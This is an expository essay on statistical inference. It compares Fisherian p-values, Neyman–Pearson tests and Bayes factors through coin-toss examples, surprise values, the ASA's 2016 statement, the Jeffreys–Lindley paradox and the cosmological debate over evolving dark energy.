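A different test statistic can give a different p-value. Someone who suspected before the tosses that the coin favoured heads might rank the totals by the number of heads. Only totals of 61 or more would then count, and this "one-sided" p-value would be 0.018. A statistic can also measure something other than the total. For Morey and colleagues' sequence 010101010101, measuring how far the number of ones is from six gives a p-value of 1, while counting the switches between 0 and 1 gives 1 in 2,048.

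Fisher accepted that the same data can contradict a hypothesis in several ways, and thought that experimenters know which discrepancy interests them. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, points out that Fisher never asked why his test statistics were the right ones. Neyman and Pearson took up that question, and their answer required an alternative hypothesis. When both hypotheses are simple, the best statistic is the likelihood ratio.

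Suppose the alternative to the fair coin is that θ, the chance of heads, is 0.6. The likelihood ratio for 61 heads is then 11.2, and this is the Bayes factor. Each additional head multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so totals with more heads always have larger ratios. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would produce a ratio of at least 11.2, which is 0.018.

### Why p is uniform under the null

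Suppose H0 is true and the test statistic is continuous. For any α between 0 and 1, there is a cut-off that the statistic reaches with probability α. Results at or beyond the cut-off have p-values of α or less, and all other results have larger ones. The probability that p is at most α is therefore α, so every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If 1,000 laboratories each test a true null hypothesis, about 50 will get a p-value below 0.05, and about 50 will get one between 0.90 and 0.95.

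The number of heads is a whole number, so p jumps from 0.057 at 60 heads to 0.035 at 61. A fair coin therefore gives a p-value of 0.05 or less with probability 0.035, rather than 0.05.

This property guarantees that someone who rejects a null hypothesis only when p is 0.05 or less will, in the long run, reject at most 5% of the true null hypotheses they test. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) defines a p-value as any statistic with this guarantee, whether or not it came from a tail area. Because the guarantee covers only true null hypotheses, it doesn't limit the share of rejections that are mistaken. It holds only if the calculation matches the experiment, including the rule for when to stop tossing.

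### Fisher's measure and Neyman and Pearson's rule

For Fisher, a p-value measured how strongly the data conflicted with H0. *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (Rafi and Greenland, 2019) compares it to an exam percentile, since it shows where the observed result falls among all the results that H0 allows. A researcher then considers this number along with everything else known about the problem.

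Neyman and Pearson wanted a rule for deciding between two actions, rejecting H0 or provisionally accepting it. The experimenter first chooses an acceptable rate of false rejections, α, and then looks for the rule that makes false acceptances as rare as possible. With α at 0.05, the two-sided rule for the coin is to reject H0 at 39 heads or fewer and at 61 or more. The test's power, which is the probability of rejecting H0 when it is false, is 0.46 if θ is 0.6 and 0.98 if θ is 0.7. Both 61 heads and 90 heads lead to rejection, and the exact p-value has no use after the decision. As Chugg and colleagues note, strict followers of Neyman and Pearson deny that a p-value is a measure of evidence.

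Fisher called the long-run calculation "absurdly academic", because no scientist rejects hypotheses at the same fixed level year after year. Lehmann finds this criticism surprising because Fisher had done more than anyone to make 5% the standard, while Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two kinds of error to the investigator. Egon Pearson credited Fisher's tables, which listed results only for selected levels such as 5% and 1%, with suggesting the idea. He wrote to Neyman in 1978 that without the tables the control of false rejections "would not have come so readily". Lehmann concludes that the two theories are complementary in practice.

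The same p-value usually serves both for making decisions and for measuring how much the data conflict with a hypothesis, but not always. For 61 heads, the usual p-value is 0.035 for "θ is exactly 0.5" and 0.018, from a one-sided test, for "θ is 0.5 or less". The second claim must be true if the first is, yet the data seem to conflict with it more. That is a fault in a measure of conflict, but not in a pair of decision rules, since each keeps to its own error rate. Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, argues that critics who call p-values incoherent have taken p-values designed for optimal decisions and read them as evidence. He would require that a hypothesis never have a higher p-value than another hypothesis it implies. One way to meet this requirement for the coin is to give a range of θ the largest two-sided p-value of any θ in it, which makes both p-values 0.035.

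### Surprise in bits

The p-value scale is hard to read because equal distances on it don't mean equal differences in conflict. Rafi and Greenland convert p to a surprise value, or S-value:

s = −log2(p)

The S-value, −log2(p), is the number of heads in a row that would be as improbable with a fair coin as a p-value of p or less is under H0. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in one toss.

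| p-value | s, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 |
| 0.035 (61 heads) | 4.8 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 |

The p-values 0.9999 and 0.90 are a small fraction of a coin toss apart, while 0.10 and 0.0001, which differ by about the same amount, are ten tosses apart. P-values of 0.06 and 0.03, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold, are one toss apart.

According to *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025), the coin is a familiar benchmark for comparing amounts of surprise, but there is no universal scale for how many bits count as high. How much surprise is enough to act on depends on the situation.

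Good's weight of evidence is also a logarithm, but of the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses. The 61 heads give 4.8 bits of surprise under the fair coin, but the weight of evidence for the uniform prior against the fair coin is only about half a bit.

### The tail and the observed result

Only a fifth of the p-value for 61 heads is the probability of getting exactly 61 heads. Another fifth is the probability of 39 heads, and the rest comes from totals further from 50. A Bayes factor uses only the probability of 61 heads.

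The experimenter knows the exact total, but the p-value is calculated only from the fact that it was at least 11 away from 50. The tail area would be the probability of the data if the experimenter had reported only that fact. Because other totals also fit this description, the p-value depends on the probabilities of results that nobody observed. It therefore also depends on the stopping rule, which helps determine what those results could have been.

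### One hypothesis or two

The two-sided p-value for 61 heads is 0.035 whatever the alternative is, while the Bayes factor against the fair coin ranged from 2 × 10^-12 to 11.5, depending on H1. Getting 61 heads strongly favours a fair coin over one with a 0.9 chance of heads, but the p-value doesn't reflect this because its calculation never uses the 0.9.

### Support for the null

A large p-value doesn't support H0, even though a small one counts against it. When exactly half of the tosses are heads, p is 1 after 10 tosses, after 100 and after 10,000. The Bayes factor for the fair coin against the uniform prior is 2.7, 8 and about 80, respectively. More data can increase the Bayes factor in favour of a true null hypothesis, but they don't push p towards 1. When a hypothesis such as "θ is 0.5" is true, its p-value is uniformly distributed whatever the sample size.

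Researchers often read a large p-value as support for the tested hypothesis anyway. Rafi and Greenland reanalyse a study by Brown and colleagues of antidepressant prescriptions in pregnancy and later autism in the child. After adjusting for other differences between the mothers, Brown and colleagues estimated that the rate of autism was 61% higher among the exposed children. The p-value for "no association" was 0.0505, just above the 0.05 threshold, and they reported no association. Rafi and Greenland calculated a p-value of 0.37 for a different hypothesis, that exposure is associated with a doubled rate. These p-values correspond to 4.3 bits of information against no association and only 1.4 bits against a doubling.

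They also think that any statistic, including a Bayes factor, can support a hypothesis only relative to background assumptions that may be wrong. That is a fair warning about claims that a hypothesis is true, but not about the narrower claim that the hypothesis predicted the data better than a rival.

### Five tosses of a coin

*Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads five times in five tosses. A fair coin does this with probability (1/2)^5, or 1/32. No result has more heads, so the one-sided p-value is also 1/32, or 0.031, which is 5 bits of surprise.

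Aust and colleagues consider two alternatives to a fair toss. One is that the coin has heads on both sides. This would make five heads certain, so the Bayes factor in its favour is 32. The other is that the person tossing the coin always started with heads facing up, which experiments suggest makes heads slightly more likely. They represent this with a prior on θ with mean 0.515 and standard deviation 0.008. The Bayes factor for this hypothesis is only 1.17, because its predictions are nearly the same as those of a fair toss.

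If the fifth toss had been tails, the result would have been four heads. The probability of exactly four heads from a fair coin is 5/32, or about 0.156. Adding the 1/32 for five heads gives a p-value of 0.1875.

| Result | One-sided p | Two-headed coin against fair toss | Slight bias against fair toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 0.031 | 32 | 1.17 |
| Four heads, one tail | 0.187 | 0 | 1.09 |

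A two-headed coin can't land tails, so a single tail refutes it. The Bayes factor for the fair coin against the two-headed coin is then infinite, while the p-value for the fair coin rises from 0.031 to 0.187. Aust and colleagues point out that the p-value "is not concerned with" the two-headed coin. We would need a second p-value, calculated with the two-headed coin as the null, to see that the tail conflicts with it.

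With five heads, the Bayes factor of 32 equals 1/p. They match here because no result could have been more extreme and the observed result was certain under the rival hypothesis. If five tails would have been equally surprising, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, but both Bayes factors stay the same.

### A p-value with a prior in it

It might seem that the two numbers differ mainly because one uses a prior and the other doesn't. A method that the statistician George Box published in 1980 shows otherwise. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, treat the prior on the parameters as part of the model, as a Bayes factor does, and derive the same prior predictive distribution. They then calculate a tail area from it:

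p = P(a result that the model made no more probable than the one observed)

The test statistic is the predictive probability, and the null hypothesis is the whole model, including its prior. A very small p-value is a reason to doubt the model before using it to estimate anything. If the prior puts all its weight on one value of the parameter, the check becomes an ordinary significance test.

*Bayesian Model Checking* (Theimer, 2022) applies the check to equipment that must work in more than 90% of trials. A confident analyst uses a prior equivalent to 99 earlier successes and one failure. If the equipment then works in only 17 of 20 trials, or 85%, the posterior probability that it meets the requirement is still 0.998, because the prior outweighs the data. But under the model, the probability of 17 or fewer successes was only 0.004, so the analyst has good reason to question the prior.

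This p-value includes a prior, but it can still disagree sharply with a Bayes factor. In the earlier test of a normal mean, for example, the 50 measurements have a sample mean 2 standard errors from zero (z = 2). Under H0 the mean is zero, and under H1 it has a normal prior with standard deviation τ.

| τ | p-value for H0 | Prior predictive p-value for H1 | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.046 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
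| 100 | 0.046 | 0.998 | 96 |

In the second row, the data conflict with H0 and fit H1 almost perfectly, yet the Bayes factor favours H0 by 96 to 1. Under H1 with τ = 100, a z close to any particular number was very improbable, but nearly all other values were even less probable than one close to 2. The prior predictive p-value compares the observed result with other results under the same hypothesis, whereas the Bayes factor compares the probability of the observed result under two hypotheses.

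The uniform prior for the coin is an extreme case. It gives all 101 totals the same probability, so the prior predictive p-value is always 1 and, as Theimer says, no outcome can be surprising. The p-value is therefore the same for 50 heads, which favours the fair coin by 8 to 1, and for 100 heads, which favours the uniform prior by about 10^28 to 1.

Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, call Box's number a "bona fide p-value" because it is uniformly distributed when the parameter comes from the prior and the data come from the model. A posterior predictive p-value lacks this property because it uses the data twice, to fit the model and to judge the fit, which makes the model look better than it should. In one of their examples, with ten measurements and a wide prior, the posterior predictive p-value is close to one half over a broad range of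 sample means. A value of 0.2 may therefore be much more surprising than it looks. Hjort and colleagues correct this by calculating how often the model would produce a posterior predictive p-value at least as small.

### Jeffreys's objection

In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys objected to tail areas because a hypothesis that may be true is rejected because it "failed to predict observable results that have not occurred". He thought this "a remarkable procedure". With 61 heads, the p-value is small partly because a fair coin very rarely gives 70 heads. But the coin did not give 70 heads, so the low probability of that total under H0 seems correct.

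The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends error-probability methods, replies in a blog post, *Sir Harold Jeffreys' (tail area) one-liner* (2016), that including the more extreme results makes a null hypothesis harder to reject. For 61 heads, it raises the probability from 0.0071 to 0.035. After a million tosses of a fair coin, every possible total is improbable, so a test that rejected H0 for any improbable result would always reject it. Using the tail area prevents this, because p is small only when H0 would rarely produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one.

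A reader of the post adds that H0 does make a prediction, which failed. A fair coin has a 96% probability of giving between 40 and 60 heads. Someone who predicts a total in that range and then sees 61 rejects H0 because of the result that occurred.

Richard Morey, who co-wrote the buttered-toast example, illustrates Jeffreys's point in a reply in the comments. Two null hypotheses both give the observed result a probability of 0.049. The first gives more extreme results a probability of zero, so its p-value is 0.049 and a test at the 5% level rejects it. The second gives them a probability of 0.02, so its p-value is 0.069 and the test does not reject it. The two hypotheses predicted the observed result equally well, and the test rejects the first only because that hypothesis gave no probability to results that did not occur.

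Mayo's reply explains why a test of one hypothesis without an alternative needs a tail area, but it doesn't remove the oddity in Morey's example. A Bayes factor avoids that oddity because both hypotheses would do equally well against any third one. A defender of error rates can accept the different verdicts, because a rule that rejects at this result or beyond would wrongly reject the first hypothesis 4.9% of the time and the second 6.9%, and only the first rate is below 5%. Jeffreys's objection is therefore strong against p-values as measures of the evidence in one result, but weak against using them to control errors.

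### Testing without a rival

The main advantage of a p-value is that it can count against a hypothesis before anyone has thought of a better one. Suppose that 100 tosses give 70 heads, and the only hypotheses are θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.9. The Bayes factor favours the fair coin by about 1,260 to 1. The p-value is 0.00008 (two-sided) for the fair coin and about 0.00000002 (one-sided) for θ = 0.9. The Bayes factor correctly identifies the better hypothesis, but the p-values show that both fit the data poorly.

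Box (1982), in *Ecumenism in Statistics*, saw this as a reason to use both kinds of inference. He thought that Bayesian methods completely solve the problem of estimation and can help judge the relative plausibility of several models. But they take the models as given, so they can't handle what he considered the most essential part of criticism, finding out whether a model is wrong in a way nobody has specified. In a 1977 passage that Greenland quotes, David Cox similarly argued that early in a model's development, the null may be the only hypothesis anybody has formulated, so there is nothing to compare it with.

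Statisticians disagree about whether there can be evidence against a single hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues report that statisticians in the error-probability tradition call for such evidence and that likelihoodists explicitly reject it. The example of 70 heads seems to support the error-probability view, at least for the modest claim that something is wrong with both hypotheses.

A p-value still depends partly on alternatives to H0. Mayo says that someone using Fisher's tests is implicitly interested in certain departures from H0 and chooses the test statistic accordingly. A small p-value also counts against the whole set of assumptions behind the calculation, so 70 heads might mean that the tosses were not independent. Few models are exactly right, so a large enough sample will give a small p-value for almost any model, even one that is accurate enough for its purpose.

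### The American Statistical Association's statement

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) published a statement on p-values, the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) explain in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* that the ASA's board was worried about the reliability of published research and about responses such as a psychology journal's ban on p-values. The ASA consulted more than two dozen experts, who found points of intense disagreement as easily as points of agreement.

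The statement says that a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified model, and that this can be evidence against the null hypothesis or the assumptions behind it. But a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, and it doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect. The statement advises against basing a scientific conclusion or a policy only on whether p passes a threshold, and says researchers should report how many analyses they ran. The last of its six principles is that "by itself, a p-value does not provide a good measure of evidence". A value near 0.05 is only weak evidence against the null, and a large value is not evidence for it, because many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better. The statement lists Bayes factors among the possible supplements to p-values or replacements for them, and notes that all of these rely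 on further assumptions.

The words "by itself" matter in the sixth principle, which critics of p-values often cite, because under the first principle p-values can still serve as evidence. Greenland, who contributed to the drafting, thinks a p-value measures one limited dimension of evidence and that no single number could measure all of it. He compares this to buying trousers, which requires both a waist size and a leg length.

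The drafters argued at some length over the sentence about 0.05. To keep the statement simple, they left out alternative hypotheses, types of error and power, though not everyone agreed with that choice. As a result, the statement gives no standard for calling evidence "weak". Bayesian critics usually supply one by comparing H0 with an alternative. Rafi and Greenland also conclude that the evidence is weak, but they don't use an alternative. They reason that a p-value of 0.05 is barely more surprising than four heads in a row from a fair coin.

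## How far the two numbers disagree on the same data

Most Bayesian statisticians consider a p-value of 0.05 weak evidence against the null hypothesis, because no alternative can make such data much more probable than the null does. The exact limit depends on which alternatives we allow.

### The strongest case against the null

The earlier normal example has n measurements with variance 1 and a null hypothesis, H0, that their mean μ is zero. If the sample mean lies z standard errors from zero, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to z = 1.96.

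The alternative that predicts the data best puts all its weight on the observed sample mean. It makes the data exp(z²/2) times as probable as H0 does, which is 6.8 times for a z of 1.96. As with the coin, no prior can exceed this limit, which Edwards, Lindman and Savage explained to psychologists in 1963. Alexander Etz's blog series *Understanding Bayes* calls this alternative an "oracle prior", because only someone who had already seen the result could choose it. With this prior and a z of 1.96, a reader who began with even odds would still give H0 a probability of 13%.

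People who suspect an effect rarely know its size, so a prior spread around zero is more realistic. The normal prior centred on zero that is most favourable to H1 gives

BF10 = exp((z² − 1)/2) / z

for a positive z above 1. At p = 0.05 this is only 2.1. Edwards and colleagues gave this limit too. In 1987 James Berger and Thomas Sellke extended the argument to every prior that is symmetric around zero and never rises as it moves away from it. The best of these spreads its weight evenly over about 2.8 standard errors on each side of zero, and it gives 2.4.

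Sellke, Bayarri and Berger took a different route in 2001 by treating the p-value itself as the data. If H0 is true, p is uniform, so its density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. If H1 is true, small values should be more common. They described this with the density ξp^(ξ − 1), where ξ (xi) lies between 0 and 1 and a lower ξ piles up more of the probability near zero. The Bayes factor against H0 is the height of this curve at the observed p. It is greatest when ξ is −1/ln p, which gives

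BF10 ≤ 1/(−e × p × ln p)

for any p below 1/e, or about 0.37. The formula needs nothing but the p-value.

| p-value | Best single value of μ | Sellke–Bayarri–Berger limit | Best normal prior centred on zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 2.46 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 27.6 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.005 | 51 | 13.9 | 11.1 |
| 0.001 | 224 | 53 | 41 |

The middle column is a limit only for alternatives that resemble the assumed curves. Kipping and Benneke (2025), in *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances*, list its assumptions and say that any proper prior will do. That is too broad, because a narrow prior around the observed mean is proper and gives a Bayes factor of almost 6.8. Predicting the direction of the effect also raises the limit. Etz calculates that a researcher who expected a positive effect and so used only the upper half of a normal prior could reach about 4 at p = 0.05 and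 13 at p = 0.01.

All these figures are upper bounds on the evidence against H0. There is no corresponding lower bound, so a small p-value does not guarantee any evidence against H0.

### The same p-value in a larger study

The next table keeps p at 0.05 and gives μ a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 under H1. Only the number of measurements changes.

| Measurements | Sample mean | BF01 | Probability of H0, starting from even odds |
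|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 14.7 | 0.94 |

A test at the 5% level rejects H0 in every row, while the Bayes factor moves from weak evidence against H0 to strong evidence for it. This disagreement is called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. For any p-value, however small, the Bayes factor can support H0 to any chosen strength if the sample is large enough. For a z of 5, the standard for a discovery in particle physics, the Bayes factor begins to favour H0 at about 72 billion measurements.

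The rows describe four different studies, not one growing study. If μ were 0.1, a study with 10,000 measurements would typically give a z of 10, and both numbers would count overwhelmingly against H0. For z to stay at 1.96, the sample mean has to shrink towards zero along with the standard error.

Under H0, the p-value falls between 0.04 and 0.05 in one study in 100, whatever the sample size. Under H1, it falls in that range in about one study in 53 when there are 10 measurements, but in only about one in 1,300 when there are 10,000, because nearly every effect that H1 allows would then give a far smaller p-value. A p-value just under 0.05 is therefore more typical of H1 in a small study but of H0 in a very large one.

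The reversal can occur even without a spread-out prior. Suppose H1 is that μ is exactly 0.5. With z at 1.96, the data favour H1 by 6.4 to 1 after 10 measurements, but favour H0 by 15 to 1 after 100, because the sample mean is then 0.196, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5.

*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2025) discusses an example with 52,263,471 successes in 104,490,000 trials. The proportion of successes is 0.5001768, and z is 3.6. The p-value for the hypothesis that the chance of success is exactly one half is 0.0003, yet a uniform prior from 0 to 1 gives a Bayes factor of about 12 in favour of that hypothesis. If the prior covers only 0.499 to 0.501, the Bayes factor is about 42 against it.

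### Where the fault lies

Some statisticians blame the p-value. In 1986 D. J. Johnstone called the result a "reductio ad absurdum of Fisher's logic for tests of significance". The biostatistician Jerome Cornfield made a similar case in 1966, which Etz summarises. Cornfield used the name "α-postulate" for the idea that any two hypotheses rejected at the same level have equal evidence against them, and argued through examples that it is false. The comparison of μ = 0 with μ = 0.5 also shows that it is false, because the same p-value goes with 6.4 to 1 for one hypothesis and 15 to 1 for the other. Neither calculation uses a prior on μ.

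That is a good argument against reading p as a measure of evidence without considering the sample size. Someone who uses p-values to make decisions can reply that the threshold should become stricter as the sample grows. With 100 measurements, a one-sided 5% test of 0 against 0.5 rejects a true H0 5% of the time and misses a true effect only 0.04% of the time. Raising the cut-off to a sample mean of 0.25 makes both error rates 0.6%. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in the cosmology paper *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, see the five-sigma rule of particle physics as such an adjustment, made after experience with false discoveries.

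Other statisticians blame the Bayesian set-up. Robert thinks the paradox is mainly about the failure of Bayes factors with improper priors. Wijayatunga blames the sharp null hypothesis, since people who propose a value of one half seldom mean to rule out 0.5001. If we treat everything from 0.4995 to 0.5005 as equal to one half, the observed proportion of 0.5001768 is well inside the range and the disagreement disappears. A single point approximates a small range well only while the standard error is wider than the range, and in this example the range is about 20 standard errors wide. Using a range works for quantities whose exact value nobody cares about, but it doesn't help when a theory predicts one exact value, as Haldane's did for genes on different chromosomes.

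Changing the prior also changes the sample size at which the paradox appears. With 10,000 measurements and p = 0.05, reducing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.05 lowers BF01 from 14.7 to 0.8.

In *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Defended and Calibrated by Bayesian Model Checking*, Bickel (2021) argues that when a very small p-value leaves H0 with a high posterior probability, the disagreement is a reason to doubt the Bayesian model rather than the p-value, because the model as a whole must have made such a small p-value improbable. In his example, a standard deviation is either 1 (H0) or 1.1, and the prior odds are 10 to 1 for H0. Learning that p is 0.005 or less leaves H0 with a probability of about five in six. But under the model, the probability of a p-value that small was only 0.6%, so perhaps neither 1 nor 1.1 is right.

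Bickel's argument is sound for that example but doesn't resolve the paradox. He updates on the fact that p is *at most* some threshold. With 10,000 measurements, even prior odds and a prior standard deviation of 1, the model gives a 52% probability that p is at most 0.05, so it passes his check. The posterior probability of H0 is about 0.05 given only that p is at most 0.05, but 0.94 given that p is exactly 0.05, because H1 makes tiny p-values very likely and one near 0.05 very unlikely. Bickel defends using only the threshold when reliable priors are lacking, but a researcher who knows the exact p-value then discards the most important information.

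Ong and colleagues think the only clear consensus is that the paradox reflects "the different questions being asked". This description seems right, but it doesn't fully resolve the problem for readers, who usually want to know whether to believe in an effect. They can't judge that from a p-value of 0.05 without the sample size and some idea of how large the effect might be.

### Jeffreys's approximation

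Jeffreys found a way to include the sample size in the 1930s. When the data are precise compared with the prior, the likelihood is close to zero except near the estimate, so the average over the prior depends almost entirely on the prior's density there. We can therefore replace the integral with that density. For the unit-information prior, this leads to the familiar √n × exp(−z²/2). The second factor is close to 3p for the p-values that researchers care about most, so

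BF01 ≈ 3p√n, for p up to 0.10.

For n = 100 and p = 0.05, the rule gives a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of H0, the same as in the table of sample sizes. For p = 0.005 and the same n, it gives 6.7 against H0, while the exact formula for a unit-information prior centred on zero gives 4.9. The rule exaggerates the evidence against H0 when p is very small, because exp(−z²/2) is then larger than 3p. At p = 0.001, it is about 50% larger.

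For a comparison of two groups, n is the effective sample size, which is the product of the two group sizes divided by their sum. Two groups of 50 people therefore give an n of 25, not 100.

Aust and colleagues compared Jeffreys's approximation, computed from the p-value, with default Bayes factors for 704 published t-tests, which compare means when the variance is unknown. The default Bayes factors used a Cauchy prior with a scale of 1. Jeffreys thought an error of up to a factor of 3 would seldom matter, and the approximation exceeded that only in very small samples, where it understated strong evidence for an effect. They also tried the approximation on 39 published comparisons of two proportions, using two different Bayesian tests. It followed the Bayes factors closely, although the p-values alone showed no clear relationship to them.

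These checks show that the approximation reproduces a default Bayes factor. They don't test whether the default prior suits the question. A researcher with a different prior can adjust the result by comparing the two priors' densities at the estimate. If the new prior's density there is twice the default's, BF01 halves.

Under the approximation, BF01 approaches √n as p approaches 1. This is the most support that a study with n measurements can give H0 under this prior. Nine measurements can give at most 3 to 1 in favor of H0, and 100 can give at most 10 to 1. A report of "no effect" from 20 people cannot be strong evidence for H0 on this scale, however close p is to 1. In large samples, p-values above 0.10 can be moderate or even strong evidence for H0, although many textbooks treat them as no evidence either way.

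Aust and colleagues compare the approximation with the verbal labels that some textbooks attach to p-values, such as "strong" for values between 0.01 and 0.001. These labels match the usual ones for Bayes factors only when the effective sample size is about 8. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 3.65 to 1 against H0 with 50 measurements, but 3.63 to 1 in favour of H0 with 10,000.

### Published t-tests

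Many of the 704 t-tests came from an earlier survey, *Statistical Evidence in Experimental Psychology* (Wetzels et al., 2011), which computed a default Bayes factor for each of 855 t-tests from recent psychology articles. The p-values and Bayes factors almost always agreed about which hypothesis the data supported, but often disagreed about how strongly. Of the results with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, 70% had a Bayes factor below 3 to 1, which counts as only "anecdotal" evidence.

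The ceilings explain most of this. The best normal prior centred on zero gives a Bayes factor of 2.1 at p = 0.05 and reaches 3 only when p is about 0.03, and a default prior is almost never the best one for the data. The wider the default prior, the more results would have fallen in the anecdotal group. The agreement on direction is also unsurprising, because psychology experiments in those years rarely had the thousands of participants that the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox requires. In ordinary laboratory research, then, the practical disagreement is over results with p just below 0.05, which many journals would publish as findings even though their Bayes factors would be inconclusive.

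### Tests of direction

George Casella and Roger Berger found less conflict in the article printed just before Berger and Sellke's, in the same 1987 issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. They considered tests of whether μ is positive or negative, in which zero has no special status.

Suppose the prior on μ is very wide and symmetric around zero. Given the data, μ then has an approximately normal distribution centred on the sample mean, with a standard deviation of one standard error. The probability that μ is below zero is the same as the one-sided p-value, because both are the area more than z standard deviations below the centre of a normal distribution. For a z of 1.96, that area is 0.025. The two numbers are also close for the coin. After 61 heads in 100 tosses, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.014 that the coin favours tails, and the one-sided p-value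 is 0.018.

A narrower prior pulls the estimate towards zero and makes the posterior probability larger than p. With 50 measurements, a z of 2 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the posterior probability that μ is negative is 0.024, and the one-sided p-value is 0.023. If the prior standard deviation is 0.1, the posterior probability rises to 0.12. Casella and Berger showed that for many classes of priors, the p-value is the lowest posterior probability any prior in the class can produce.

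A wide prior therefore does little harm in a test of direction but badly distorts a test of whether there is any effect. Widening the prior takes weight from small positive and small negative values alike, so the comparison between the two sides hardly changes. When the test is whether there is any effect, H0 keeps all its weight at zero while H1 puts more of its weight on effects that the data rule out, which shifts the Bayes factor toward H0.

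Both kinds of test can apply to the same study. With 10,000 measurements, p = 0.05 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the data favour "positive" over "negative" by 39 to 1, and "exactly zero" over "not zero" by 14.7 to 1. These results are consistent, because an effect would almost certainly be positive if there were one, but there probably isn't. Whether p is misleading here depends on whether zero was a serious possibility. Zero is the main possibility for a claim of telepathy, but it may not be a serious one for the difference between two drugs with different chemistry, in which case the one-sided p-value is a reasonable guide to which drug works better.

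### Evolving dark energy

Cosmologists have been arguing over a disagreement of this kind since 2025. In their standard model, the dark energy that speeds up the expansion of the universe has a constant density. A rival model lets this density change over time, using two extra parameters, w0 and wa. The standard model is the special case where w0 = −1 and wa = 0, so it serves as a point null hypothesis.

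The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies and uses a characteristic distance between them to measure the expansion of the universe. The DESI team combined its second data release with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and with catalogues of exploding stars. It reported significance in sigmas, the z that corresponds to a two-sided p-value. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, computed Bayes factors for the same combinations, using the DESI team's ranges for w0 and wa.

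| Supernova catalogue added to DESI and the microwave background | Significance against constant dark energy | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 sigma | 1.8 for constant |
| Pantheon+ | 2.8 sigma | 5.5 for constant |
| Union3 | 3.8 sigma | 3.9 for evolving |
| DES-SN5YR | 4.2 sigma | 28 for evolving |

In the first row, the p-value is about 0.002, yet the data slightly favour the null. The best-fitting values of w0 and wa made the data roughly 500 times as probable as constant dark energy did. But the rival model allowed w0 to range from −3 to 1 and wa from −3 to 2, and averaging over those ranges lowered the probability it gave the data by a factor of about 900.

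In their 2026 paper, Ong and colleagues attribute the gap to the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. They also used simulation to check the p-value for the DESI data alone. The usual large-sample formula gives 0.093, but one million simulated data sets gave 0.066, so the formula slightly understated the evidence against the null. The Bayes factor for the same data is 4.3 in favour of constant dark energy. Simulating the larger data combinations would take far too much computing, so the sigma levels for those combinations come from the formula.

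The choice of prior matters at least as much as the choice between the two methods. Layton, Hall and Robertson (2026), in *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior*, repeated the comparison for DESI, the microwave background and the DES-SN5YR supernovae. With uniform priors, the data favoured evolving dark energy by 38 to 1. They then used the Jeffreys prior, a general rule that gives more weight to parameter values where a small change would greatly alter the predicted data. With this prior, the data favoured constant dark energy by 250 to 1, although the estimates of w0 and wa barely changed.

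Layton and colleagues consider the Jeffreys prior more objective than the uniform one, and its result depends less on the chosen parameter range. Shrinking the range changed the log marginal likelihood by at most 0.1, compared with up to 1.36 for the uniform prior. But the Jeffreys prior puts most of its weight near w0 = 0 and wa = 0, where dark energy would behave like ordinary matter and the universe would not be accelerating. The 250 to 1 is therefore mostly evidence against dark energy of that kind, which nobody was defending. Layton and colleagues claim only that the preference for evolving dark energy depends on the prior, and their numbers establish that.

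The disagreement does not extend to parameter estimates. *Bayesian and frequentist perspectives agree on dynamical dark energy* (2025) reports that the 95% intervals for w0 and wa are much the same under both approaches. The two approaches therefore agree on which values fit the data, but differ on how much that fit should count in favour of a model that also allowed many other values.

Part of the signal came from a conflict between datasets, which neither number is designed to detect. Ong and colleagues found that, if dark energy is constant, the DES-SN5YR catalogue conflicts with the DESI data at 2.95 sigma, and that the rival model did well because its extra parameters could absorb the conflict. The supernova team later recalibrated its brightness measurements, and *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025) reports that the significance fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma, with odds of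 about 5 to 1 for evolving dark energy. Ong and colleagues, who used wider priors and a different set of microwave measurements, get 1.3 to 1 for constant dark energy from the recalibrated catalogue. The two Bayesian results differ by a factor of nearly 7, but either would be a poor basis for announcing new physics, even though 3.2 sigma sounds much more impressive on its own.

### Bayes factors reported as sigmas

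Astronomers who study planets around other stars often convert Bayes factors to sigmas before publishing them. The practice goes back to *How to Distinguish between Cloudy Mini-Neptunes and Water/Volatile-Dominated Super-Earths* (2013), by Björn Benneke and Sara Seager, which included a conversion table for readers used to sigmas. The table inverts the Sellke–Bayarri–Berger formula to find the p-value whose limit equals the Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 21 becomes 3.0 sigma, and one of 150 becomes 3.6.

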